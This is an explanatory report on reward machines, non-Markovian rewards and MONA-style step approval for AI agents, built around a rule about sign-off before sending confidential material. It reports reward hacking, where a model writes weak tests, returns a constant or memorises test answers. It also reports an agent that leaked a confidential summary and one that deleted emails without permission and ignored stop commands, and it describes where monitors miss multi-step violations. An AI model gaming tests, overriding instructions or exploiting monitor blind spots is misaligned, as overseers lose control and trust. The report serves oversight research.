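# Reward machines and history-dependent rewards for approving AI agents' actions across steps

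## Why can approving each action by itself miss a forbidden sequence?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its behaviour and making well-scored behaviour more likely. Developers use it on game-playing programs, robots and, at scale since 2022, large language models, including those that read files, run software and send messages on a person's behalf. What the program learns depends on whether the score covers only the end result, each action by itself, or each action in light of everything before it. The choice matters a lot for rules about order, because the same action can be allowed or forbidden depending on what happened earlier.

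### The vocabulary

The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions. At each step it is in some *state*, meaning its situation as the model of the task describes it, and it picks an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that turns states into actions. After each action comes a *reward*, which is just a number. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment until the end of the episode (one run of the task), and later rewards usually count for less. A *discount* γ between 0 and 1 does the shrinking, once for every step of delay:

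Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 1 a reward counts in full however late it arrives. With γ = 0 only the very next one counts.

The standard model that holds these pieces together is the Markov decision process:

M = (S, A, p, r, γ)

Here S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, p gives the probability of each possible next state, r gives the reward, and γ is the discount factor. "Markov" means that p and r depend only on the current state and action. If a past event still matters, the state has to include a record of it, and whether it does depends on how the task is described.

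The usual description of language models includes all the text so far in the state. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), defines the state as the prompt plus everything generated so far, and the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one). The reward, though, is typically zero at every intermediate step, with a single score for the finished output. So the function that scores the model may use only a small part of the text, even when the model has access to all of it.

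### Scoring results and scoring actions

Rewarding the final result is appealing because nobody has to judge the steps. A run scores high if its program passes the tests or its answer matches the key. But this kind of reward leaves the steps unconstrained, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, points out, and agents trained this way find shortcuts.

With *approval*, by contrast, an overseer, either a person or a model standing in for one, scores how useful and acceptable a single action seems. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the idea in a 2014 essay, now available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He imagines an agent called Arthur that estimates how its overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. That action may not be the one that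 works best. At chess, for example, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist. Christiano thinks that in return Arthur would fail less badly. If Hugh rates actions lazily, Arthur works half-heartedly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal pursues that goal in earnest.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training reinforces each action only by the reward for its own step, ignoring later rewards (myopic optimization). The overseer looks ahead when setting that reward, and raises it if the action seems likely to help the rest of the task (non-myopic approval). The agent can still learn actions whose benefits come later, such as outlining a report before writing it, provided the overseer can see those benefits.

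The two objectives look like this. In state sᵢ, ordinary full-horizon training favours the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

where E is the average over what may happen from then until the end of the episode. MONA deletes the bracket and puts approval in its place:

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

The term rᴵ is the task's immediate reward, often zero until the end, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects. In *MONA*, a blog post with the same short title as the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the bracket "foresight-via-optimization" and the approval term rᴬ "foresight-via-reward". Most of the power of reinforcement learning comes from the bracket, as do the plans that no human predicted.

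The overseer may read the agent's explanation of an action, or spend days researching its likely effects, but may not wait for the results and score the action by them. A score based on results would carry later rewards back to earlier actions, as full-horizon training does. Christiano had earlier allowed this, listing hindsight among the aids that Hugh might use.

### Reward hacking, in one step or in several

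This machinery targets reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In *single-step reward hacking*, a policy takes an undesired action that receives a high reward. For example, a chatbot tells users what they already believe because users rate agreement highly. In *multi-step reward hacking*, a policy achieves a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps. The high return requires at least two of those steps together, and neither is enough alone.

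Their programming task allows both multi-step and single-step hacks. A language model first writes tests that are supposed to capture a problem, then writes a program to solve it. The tests earn reward for being valid and correct, with no credit intended for covering the problem well, and the program earns reward for passing the tests. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Daniel Filan in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025) that under ordinary training the model often writes tests for a single corner case, such as an empty list for which the right count is zero, and then a program that always returns zero. The weak tests are correct, so they earn reward in the first step, but no more than thorough tests would. They help only in the second step, because the program passes them but would fail a decent set of tests. The high return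 depends on both steps together, so this is a multi-step hack. The same task also allows a single-step hack, in which the model has good tests but writes a program that recognises each test input and prints the expected answer.

One-step training removes the incentive to write weak tests, because the reward for passing them never reaches the step where the model wrote them. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this and report experiments that support it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast for one of those experiments from the released data. MONA does not prevent the program with the memorised answers, which the researchers dealt with separately by penalising long programs.

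They consider this tradeoff worthwhile because a single action is easier to judge than a long plan. A single action also gives the agent fewer chances to undermine the evaluation and can do less damage, especially since the developer chooses how big a step is. They also expect the agent to perform worse, since an agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate will miss brilliant moves along with harmful ones. In 2025 they advised developers against using the method on the systems of the time. They meant it for later systems whose strategies people could not evaluate.

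### An office rule

Suppose an agent's office job includes reading confidential files, getting a person to sign off on its work, and sending reports outside the organisation. After it reads a confidential file, it may not send anything outside until a person has signed off. Each sign-off covers only the reads before it, so a new confidential read requires a new sign-off.

Consider two short histories:

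- read the confidential file, obtain sign-off, send the report
- obtain sign-off, read the confidential file, send the report

The history that begins with the read obeys the rule, but the one that begins with the sign-off breaks it, because the person agreed before the agent had seen the confidential material. Suppose that the same report, word for word, goes to the same address in both. The final action is then identical, but it should be approved in the first case and disapproved in the second. A score that depends only on the action gives "send" a single value, so it must be wrong in at least one case. A wiser overseer or more training examples would not fix this. Adding the current state to the score doesn't help either if the state is only what the screen shows at that moment, because both histories end with the same finished report and address on the screen.

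Suppose the correct approval score is +1 for a permitted send and −1 for a forbidden one, and one send in ten is forbidden. If an overseer has to give every send the same score, the best choice is the average, 0.8. Forbidden sends then also earn 0.8, so training reinforces them along with the permitted ones.

Moving the penalty to every confidential read would stop the breaches, but it would also stop much of the agent's legitimate work. Adding up the scores over the whole episode doesn't help either. Both histories contain the same three actions, so if each action has a fixed score, the totals are equal. (With a discount below 1 they can differ, but only because the agent is rewarded for doing the better-scored action earlier, which has nothing to do with the rule.) Full-horizon training on such scores therefore works no better than one-step training. A reward for the result also fails if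 it depends only on whether the report arrived.

The breach takes three steps, but by the definitions above it is a single-step hack, because the forbidden send earns its approval without help from any earlier step. MONA therefore doesn't protect against it. For single-step hacks, Farquhar and colleagues suggest shrinking the step until the overseer can judge it accurately. That makes matters worse here, because a smaller step contains less of the sequence. Enlarging the step conflicts with their definition, under which a step ends wherever the environment gives a response on which the policy could act. A person's sign-off and the text of a file are both such responses.

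Experiments with monitors, which watch an agent at work but do not train it, have produced cases similar to the office example. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) describe an agent that reads a confidential file, summarizes it and emails the summary to an outsider, with no step that looks unsafe by itself. They ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated workplace tasks and compared several monitors on 72 of the resulting runs, 38 of which contained a violation. A language model that judged each action without seeing the others caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs. Giving it the three most recent actions raised detection to only 57.9% and false alarms to 47.1%. Another monitor kept track of the most sensitive data the agent had touched, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. It caught 94.7% of the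 violations, with false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs.

The size of that gap deserves some suspicion because the violation labels came largely from the same kind of rules that drive the winning monitor. Those rules go by which tool the agent called, without checking whether an email had been cleaned of private data, so a monitor with that particular memory was likely to do well. The failure of the three-action window is harder to attribute to the labels, and it fits the office rule, where any number of harmless steps can separate the read from the send. The paper's running account would still not be enough for the office, because exposure to sensitive data can only increase in it and it has no entry for a sign-off that would clear that exposure.

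MONA allows the overseer to consider earlier steps. It only bans using what happens after an action. The approval term rᴬ takes the state as an input, so approval can depend on the record of the episode if the state contains it. According to a reply in the comments under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, the overseer does "get to see the history of the trajectory". Another commenter says that a human rater's task gets harder as the record gets longer, and at some length becomes hopeless.

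For the office rule, most of that record is irrelevant. All the overseer needs to know about the past is whether the agent has read anything confidential since the last sign-off. A reward machine, a small automaton that updates its memory at every step and uses it to set the reward, could keep track of this. But the agent's own actions would then change the memory and so affect which approvals it could get later. That may create new ways to earn approval without deserving it. It may also bring back the long-range planning that one-step training is supposed to remove.

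## What is a reward over histories, and how does a reward machine compute it?

An approval score that follows the office rule has to take the past as an input. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) provides a formal model for such scores, the *non-Markovian reward decision process*. In one example, an agent earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it beforehand. The moment of delivery alone doesn't show whether anyone did.

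### Rewards that take the past as input

The model keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of a Markov decision process. Only the reward changes. It becomes a function of the whole history up to the current action:

Rₜ₊₁ = R̄(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ)

Bacchus and colleagues used only the sequence of states. Current definitions, such as the one in *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026), also include the actions. The return is still the discounted sum from the previous section, but each term now depends on a longer stretch of the episode, without including anything that happens later. Bacchus and colleagues thought an agent should earn rewards for what has actually happened, which is compatible with MONA's ban on waiting for an action's results.

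Letting the reward depend on the history makes the problem much harder to solve. Nobody can write down a reward for every history, because an episode of 20 steps with ten possible actions at each step already allows 10²⁰ sequences of actions. The policy also has to depend on the history. The standard algorithms stop working because they estimate each state's value from the states that can follow it, and a state no longer has a single value.

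As a remedy, Bacchus and colleagues proposed adding just enough of the history to each state to determine the reward. Adding the entire history always works for episodes of limited length, but the number of states then grows exponentially with that length. Often much less is enough. In *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gretton, Price and Thiébaux (2012) point out that one extra bit is enough if the agent should earn a reward only the first time it reaches a goal. A reward that depends on whether something was true exactly k steps ago requires far more memory. The state must record whether it was true at each of the last k steps, since each will later be the step that determines the reward. This takes k bits, which have 2ᵏ possible combinations.

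Bacchus and colleagues described the rewarded behaviour in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, and had an algorithm work out what to remember. With a reward machine, the designer can specify directly what to remember.

### The parts of a reward machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea, and they tidied up the definition in *Reward Machines* (2020). The machine and its event detector have these parts:

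- P, a set of events that matter to the reward, such as "the agent read a confidential file".
- L, the event detector (the literature's "labelling function"). It takes one step, consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and returns the events that occurred in it.
- U, a finite set of memory states, one of which, u₀, is the starting state. There may also be terminal states, which end the episode.
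- δᵤ, the transition function. It takes the current memory state and the events of the step, and gives the next memory state.
- δᵣ, the reward function. It takes the same two inputs and gives the reward for the step.

Suppose the machine is in memory state u, the agent takes action a, and the environment moves from s to s′. Then three things happen in order:

σ = L(s, a, s′)  (detect the events)

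r = δᵣ(u, σ)  (give the reward)

u′ = δᵤ(u, σ)  (update the memory)

The reward depends on the memory before the step. After the step, the machine keeps only u′, so earlier events can affect later rewards only through u′.

Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a *simple* reward machine because δᵣ gives a number. In their general version, each memory state u has its own reward function δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′), which can depend on details that are not on the list of events. The general version fits approval better because the memory state determines which standard the overseer applies, while the overseer still judges the action. In MONA's objective, the approval term rᴬ(s, a) would become rᴬ(s, u, a).

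Both versions always give the same number for the same inputs, whereas a person who scores the same action twice may well give different scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) criticises the standard definition for leaving out noisy rewards and extends it to cover them. The office example needs only the simple version without noise.

### The office machine

Security researchers used such automata before anyone attached rewards to them. In 2000, Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* included a two-state automaton for the rule "No Send after FileRead". It starts in the "no file read" state and moves to the other when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending a message, so a monitor that follows the automaton terminates the program if it tries to send one. Unlike Schneider's automaton, the office machine can return to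 its first state, because a sign-off lifts the restriction, and it gives rewards instead of stopping the program.

It has three memory states:

- **Clear**: the agent has read nothing confidential since the last sign-off, or since the start if there has been none.
- **Restricted**: the agent has read something confidential, and nobody has signed off since.
- **Violated**: the agent sent a report while Restricted. This state is terminal.

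The machine starts in Clear. Each cell below gives the reward for an event and the memory state that follows it.

| Event | From Clear | From Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a confidential file | +0.3, Restricted | +0.3, Restricted |
| Agent reads a public file | +0.1, Clear | +0.1, Restricted |
| Agent obtains a genuine sign-off | −0.1, Clear | −0.1, Clear |
| Agent writes a sign-off note itself | −0.05, Clear | −0.05, Restricted |
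| Agent carries on without either | 0, Clear | 0, Restricted |
| Agent sends the report | +1, Clear | −5, Violated |
| Agent holds the report | 0, Clear | 0, Restricted |

The numbers are invented, but there are reasons for them. The confidential file makes for a better report than the public one. Asking for a sign-off carries a small penalty because it takes up a person's time. For simplicity, the person always agrees. A note that the agent writes itself carries a smaller penalty and should change nothing. The penalty for a forbidden send is −5, where the previous section used −1, so that it is much larger than any reward for a permitted send.

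Sending is the only event whose reward differs between the two columns. Every other action could have a fixed score, so the reward machine needs memory only to score sending.

Here are the two histories from the previous section, which contain the same three actions in different orders:

| | Read, sign-off, send | Sign-off, read, send |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Clear | Clear |
| After step 1 | +0.3, Restricted | −0.1, Clear |
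| After step 2 | −0.1, Clear | +0.3, Restricted |
| After step 3 | +1, Clear | −5, Violated |
| Total | 1.2 | −4.8 |

After two steps, both histories have earned 0.2, and the screen shows the same report in both. The same action then earns +1 in one history and −5 in the other.

The machine accepts events in any order, but later sections use a smaller task with a fixed order, three steps and no discount. In step 1, the agent reads either the confidential file or the public one. In step 2, it obtains a sign-off, writes a note itself or carries on without doing either. In step 3, it sends the report or holds it, which makes twelve possible histories. The highest total reward is 1.2, for reading the confidential file, obtaining the sign-off and sending the report. The next highest is 1.1, for reading the public file, carrying on and sending the report. An agent that reads the confidential file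 and sends the report without a sign-off gets −4.7, or −4.75 if it also wrote the note.

All of this assumes that the event detector works. Olivieri and colleagues object that most research in this area treats the detector as a black box, which they say makes errors more likely and the rule harder to interpret. In their example, a warehouse robot has to pick up a particular object, and the detector must measure whether the robot is close enough, check the object's identity and look up its weight. Detection would be harder in an office, where the detector would have to decide whether a file counts as confidential, whether an address lies outside the organisation, and whether the words "approved, go ahead" came from a person or from the agent. Most of the judgement in the office rule therefore goes into the detector, and the automaton is the easier part.

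Definitions of the machine also vary. In *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds reward machines from descriptions in ordinary language, the reward depends only on the memory states before and after the step. The office table would not work under that definition, because reading a public file and sending a permitted report both keep the machine in Clear and would have to earn the same reward. A designer could fix this by adding memory states, such as one that means "report sent".

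### Joining the memory to the state

The reward is non-Markovian if one looks only at the environment's state s. It becomes Markovian once the state is the pair (s, u). Toro Icarte and colleagues write out the resulting process, the *product* of the environment and the machine. Its transition probabilities are

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a)  if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

and its rewards are

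r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

until the machine reaches a terminal state, after which there are no more rewards.

Suppose two different histories lead to the same pair (s, u). For any action a, the next state has the same probabilities in both cases, because p depends only on s and a. If the agent takes the same action and the same s′ follows, the detector returns the same events, since its output depends only on that step. The machine then gives the same reward and moves to the same u′. Both histories therefore lead to the same new pair, and the argument applies again at each later step, so nothing else about the past can affect the transitions or rewards.

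In the office example, the state "finished report on the screen" had two correct scores for sending. The product splits it into two states, (finished report, Clear) and (finished report, Restricted), each with one correct score for sending.

The machine doesn't change the world's transition probabilities, and what happened fully determines u′. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy for the product therefore earns the same expected return as it does in the original problem, and Bacchus and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for their own expanded states. So an optimal policy for the product solves the original problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning can look for it. Such a policy's choice of action depends on both s and u, so the guarantee doesn't help an agent that can't see u or work it out from what it does see.

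Adding a reward machine's memory to the state makes the set of states larger. A machine with three memory states at most triples it. If each rule has its own machine, their numbers of memory states multiply, so two rules with three memory states each can need nine combinations. Lenaers and van Otterlo (2021) warn in *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* that such products grow quickly with the number of rules.

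### Isn't the transcript already the state?

Anyone who works with language models may wonder what all this is for. The usual state of a language model already holds all the text so far, and Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, extend this to a programming agent by adding each tool call and its output to the end:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ ∘ aₜ ∘ oₜ

Here oₜ is the output that action aₜ returns, and ∘ joins pieces of text. Under this definition, the two office histories end in different states because their transcripts differ. Every reward over histories is then a reward over states and therefore Markovian, so the office rule needs no reward machine. Some overseers do work from the transcript. For example, Huang and colleagues give another language model the history and several candidate actions, and it picks the best one according to written criteria.

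The objection is mathematically correct. It amounts to copying the whole history into the state, which Bacchus and colleagues considered and called trivial. But it shows only that the right score is some function of the transcript, and someone still has to compute that function at every step. The office machine's memory state is also a function of the transcript, and the machine computes it with little computation.

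A trained network can have all the information it needs and still fail to extract the relevant part. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with small networks and hidden automata. In each episode the network saw every symbol in a string, about half of which it chose itself, and earned a reward at the end if the automaton had finished in the right state. In the simplest task, the string had to contain an even number of 1s. With a weak learning algorithm, the network reached 66% of the best achievable score, against 67% for random play, and its internal activity held no usable trace of the automaton's state. A stronger algorithm reached about 80%. The same kind of network tracked the state perfectly when Allchin trained it directly to do so.

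It would be a stretch to conclude that a large language model would lose track of one sign-off. Allchin's networks had about 63,000 parameters and learned from a single reward at the end, and the test with language models was only a feasibility check. The office rule also looks easier than most of the automata that caused trouble. Those were mainly *permutation automata*, in which no symbol ever leads from two different states to the same one, and 86 of the 103 that Allchin held out for testing defeated the network. In the office machine, a sign-off leads to Clear from either state, so whoever tracks the rule can forget everything that came before it. (Some automata with this feature defeated the networks as well.)

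A more practical trouble with the objection is that the state of a deployed agent is often not the full transcript. Language models can take in only so much text at once, and agents on long jobs run out of room. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models built for agent work, therefore puts an extra function into the update:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ ∘ aₜ ∘ oₜ)

The function f manages the context, for example by dropping the oldest text or replacing it with a summary. If f removes the record of who read what and when, the two office histories can end in the same state again, which was the original problem. For agents whose inner workings the training system can't see, MiniMax records the context as the model received it, so an overseer who scored those records would see only what f had left. *SIRI* (2026), which describes another training method for agents, also warns that a summary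 of past interactions generally doesn't contain everything that matters about the underlying state.

Losses of this kind have already caused harm. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on the OpenClaw software to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until told. The agent began deleting anyway. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as explaining that her inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, and in doing so "it lost my original instruction". According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue reported that the agent also ignored repeated commands to stop, and that it could be stopped only from the computer hosting it.

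That is one person's account of one incident, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent the same kind of instruction in 100 sessions and had the software summarise the conversation once it reached 100,000 tokens. Before the summary, the agent deleted nothing in any session. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. In a wider test of several summarising methods, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. When a separate program extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary, more than 90% were kept.

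The separate program works roughly like a reward machine because it stores the important part outside the text that gets shortened. But it stores the wording of a rule, while the office machine has the rule built into its table and stores only whether the restriction currently applies. A record that survives lets the overseer score the next action correctly, but it doesn't make the agent obey. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to the agent right after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions.

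A developer could also save the full transcript and show it to the overseer, even if the agent has little of it left. That would address the worry about summaries, but the transcript could still grow too long for a rater to search, whereas a reward machine only looks up one cell in a table.

People can also check the table. Someone who knows the office rule but nothing about machine learning could go through its fourteen cells in a few minutes. The machine treats the same events the same way every time, whereas an overseer model that reads the transcript afresh may apply the rule differently to two transcripts that differ only in wording, and it may be hard to find out why. If a score is wrong, either the detector reported the wrong event or the table has the wrong entry, and people can tell which from the log of events.

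The machine is clear but leaves out detail. It is in the same state, Restricted, after one confidential read as after fifty, and it doesn't record which files the agent opened, who signed off or what that person saw. Suppose the agent reads a personnel file, shows a harmless draft to a manager, gets the sign-off, then pastes the salaries into the report and sends it. The agent hasn't read another confidential file since the sign-off, so the machine is still in Clear and the send earns +1. The rule as written allows this, but a manager who read the transcript would probably object.

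A designer can add memory for whatever seems to matter, but the number of states can grow quickly. Tracking sign-off separately for ten files takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory states instead of two, which makes the table too large to check by hand. The general version of the machine can use fewer states because the overseer sees the transcript as well as the memory state. The machine can then track the order of events while the overseer looks for pasted salaries.

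## Which rules about order can be turned into a machine, and how?

The three memory states for the office rule were worked out by hand, but doing this for a longer rulebook would be slow and error-prone. A designer can instead write each rule as a formula and have a standard procedure build the machine. Language models can also draft machines, and algorithms can infer them from data. The formula procedure handles many rules about order, but some rules need more memory than any reward machine has, and others stay undecided until the episode ends.

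### Writing the rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about order in time, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for specifying and checking programs. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), it has operators for time. The version for finite histories treats a history as a list of steps, each with the events that occurred in it. A formula is true or false at a given step:

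| Formula | True at a step if |
|---|---|
| X φ (next) | there is a next step, and φ is true there |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at this step or a later one |
| G φ (always) | φ is true at this step and every later one |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |
| φ W ψ (weak until) | φ U ψ is true, or φ stays true to the end |
| Y φ (previously) | there is a previous step, and φ was true there |
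| φ S ψ (since) | ψ is true now or was true earlier, and φ has been true at every step after that |

The last step of a history has no next step, so X φ ("next φ") is false there whatever φ is. A second operator, "weak next", is always true there. Favorito (2020), in *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, proposes plain X for weak next, while Olivieri and colleagues use it for the first operator, the strong version.

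Let *read* mean that the agent reads a confidential file, *signoff* that a person genuinely signs off, and *send* that the agent sends a report outside. The office rule is then

G(read → (¬send W signoff))

Whenever the agent reads a confidential file, it must send nothing until a sign-off comes, even if none ever does. This rule needs the weak until because U would require a sign-off after every read, so an agent that read a file and then dropped the job would break the rule.

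The same rule can also look backwards from each send:

G(send → ¬((¬signoff) S read))

The agent may send something only if a sign-off has followed every earlier confidential read. The formula (¬signoff) S read describes the forbidden case, where there has been no sign-off since a read, and it holds exactly when the office machine is in Restricted.

The two formulas agree when each step contains only one event. They can disagree if a read and a sign-off happen in the same step, for example when a manager attaches a confidential file to a message that says "approved". The forward-looking formula counts that sign-off as covering the file, but the backward-looking one doesn't. A designer who allows several events in a step has to decide which result is right.

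### Rewriting the formula after each event

The forward-looking formula becomes a machine through *progression*, which replaces a formula after each step with whatever still has to hold from the next step on. Gretton and colleagues use a variant of it for rewards. Two rewriting rules are enough for the office:

- G φ becomes (what remains of φ) ∧ G φ
- φ W ψ becomes (what remains of ψ) ∨ ((what remains of φ) ∧ (φ W ψ))

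An event's name becomes "true" if the event occurred in the step and "false" otherwise, and the usual simplifications apply.

Let R be the whole rule and B the ban on sending, ¬send W signoff. At the start, R has to hold. Suppose the agent then reads a confidential file. This makes *read* true, so B applies. No sign-off occurred and the agent sent nothing, so B becomes false ∨ (true ∧ B), which is B. The G operator requires R to hold at later steps too, so B ∧ R has to hold from the next step on.

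Suppose the agent now sends the report. In B, *signoff* is false and ¬send is false as well, which leaves false ∨ (false ∧ B). That is false, so the whole formula is false, and no later event can change it. If a sign-off had come instead, B would have become true and dropped out, leaving R. Here are all the cases:

| Event | From R | From B ∧ R |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential read | B ∧ R | B ∧ R |
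| Genuine sign-off | R | R |
| Send | R | false |
| Anything else | R | B ∧ R |

A second confidential read gives B ∧ B ∧ R, which simplifies to B ∧ R. Without that simplification, the formula would grow with every confidential read and construction of the machine would never end. Simplifying leaves only three formulas, which are the three memory states of the office machine. R is Clear, B ∧ R is Restricted, and false is Violated. If the agent reads a public file, writes a note to itself, carries on or holds the report, that counts as "anything else".

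The formula does not supply the rewards. As Olivieri and colleagues point out, the automaton that comes out of a formula is a simple reward machine with only two possible rewards. For more detail, Gretton and colleagues describe a list of pairs, each a backward-looking formula and a number. At every step the agent earns the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true. Six pairs reproduce every reward in the office table:

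- read : +0.3
- public read : +0.1
- signoff : −0.1
- self-written note : −0.05
- send ∧ ¬((¬signoff) S read) : +1
- send ∧ ((¬signoff) S read) : −5

Only the two pairs for sending mention the past.

### Looking forward or looking back

The backward-looking formula is quicker to translate. Gretton and colleagues give the identity that does the work:

φ S ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ))

So "φ since ψ" is true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and the whole formula was true one step ago. The machine therefore only has to remember whether the formula was true one step ago. For the office rule that is a single bit m, which starts out false:

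m (now) = read ∨ (¬signoff ∧ m (one step ago))

The machine is in Clear when m is false and in Restricted when m is true. A send while m is true moves it to Violated. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, use the same method for the general case. If every *prefix* of a run (its beginning, up to any step) must satisfy some condition, they make it impossible for the automaton to leave a failing state.

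Aminof and colleagues give the worst-case number of states in a machine built from a formula of length n. It grows exponentially, roughly as 2ⁿ, for a formula about the past, and doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for a formula about the future.

Each part of a past formula is already true or false at the current step, so the machine can store one bit per part. Parts of a future formula may still be undecided, so the machine has to store a condition on what happens next, built from those parts with "and" and "or". The number of possible conditions grows much faster than the number of bit combinations. With five parts, there are 32 combinations of bits and at most about 4.3 billion different conditions. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) proves that this double-exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case when every prefix has to satisfy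 a future formula.

Switching notation cannot shrink the smallest machine for a rule, because that machine is the same however the rule is written. It can change the formula's length, but Aminof and colleagues note that translating in either direction can make a formula exponentially longer, so neither notation is always shorter. The advantage of past formulas is that they never require a machine doubly exponential in the formula's length. They can still require an exponential one, as the condition about what was true exactly k steps ago showed.

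In practice the machines tend to be small. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, call the size manageable in most cases, and *DeepDFA* (2026) makes the same claim. But Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, describe building the automata as computationally intensive and say that practical examples rarely go beyond simple tasks, such as reaching one place while avoiding another. Both accounts may be right, since researchers are likely to publish examples whose automata came out small.

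For step-by-step approval, the past form fits better. An approver who scores a send knows the history but not what comes next, and under MONA isn't allowed to wait to find out. A past formula is evaluated at the last step of a history, as *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) explains, so the approver gets an answer when the agent sends. The future formula places the restriction at the read, when nobody yet knows whether the agent will comply, so it is useful for approval only after translation.

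After translation there is no difference, so people can write whichever form they find easier. Brafman and colleagues report that specialists in checking programs consider future formulas more natural. One of their own examples is a good advertisement for the past, though. A robot must obtain permission before each entry to a restricted area. They write this as a regular expression, which is a pattern built from events by sequence, choice and repetition:

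((¬enter)\*; permission; (¬enter)\*; enter)\*; (¬enter)\*

The star means "any number of times, including none". They remark that the equivalent future formula is not immediate. With past operators it takes one line:

G(enter → Y((¬enter) S permission))

At each entry, there must have been a permission since the last entry.

### Rules that only the end can settle

Once the agent has sent a report while Restricted, nothing it does later can undo the breach. A rule that a prefix can break for good like this is a *safety* rule. A *guarantee* rule, such as "send a report at some point", is one that a prefix can satisfy for good. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses two further classes, for conditions that hold at infinitely many prefixes or at all but finitely many, which matter only for runs that never end.

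"Every opened file is eventually closed" behaves differently from both the send rule and the guarantee. With a single file, it is

G(open → F close)

While the episode is still running, no prefix can guarantee that this rule will fail or that it will hold, because the agent may still close the file or open it again. Brindise and colleagues label a rule on an unfinished run true if it will hold however the run continues, false if it will fail however the run continues, and "open" otherwise. This report uses "undecided" for the third label to avoid confusion with open files. The office rule becomes false if the agent breaks it and otherwise stays undecided, while the file rule stays undecided until the last step.

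An approver can give feedback before then. The machine's memory shows whether the file is currently open, and the approver can judge whether the agent is still likely to close it. An open file is a concern one step before the end of a long job, but not halfway through. This judgment is a forecast of the kind MONA requires from its overseer, so it may be wrong.

The approver can also score parts of a rule. In an example by Brindise and colleagues, an agent has to collect two keys. Once it has the first, that half of the task is true although the whole is still undecided, so an approver could credit the agent for it. They label each part of a formula separately because progression merges the remaining requirements into one formula, which hides the status of each part. But an approver who rewards every file closing would also reward an agent that opens files only to close them.

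A neater solution is to turn the file rule into a safety rule. Suppose that the agent ends the episode with an action called *finish*. Then the designer can require

G(finish → ¬((¬close) S open))

This rule is the backward-looking office formula with different event names, so a machine with the same three memory states can enforce it. The approver disapproves of finishing while the file is open, and doesn't need to predict what the agent will do later. But this works only if the agent decides when to finish. If a time limit ends the episode while the file is open, there is no finishing action to disapprove of. A deadline for closing the file can help in that case. If the agent must close the file within ten steps of opening it, a prefix of the episode can break the rule, but the machine has to count the steps. Twelve memory states are enough: one for a closed file, ten for how long the file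 has been open, and Violated.

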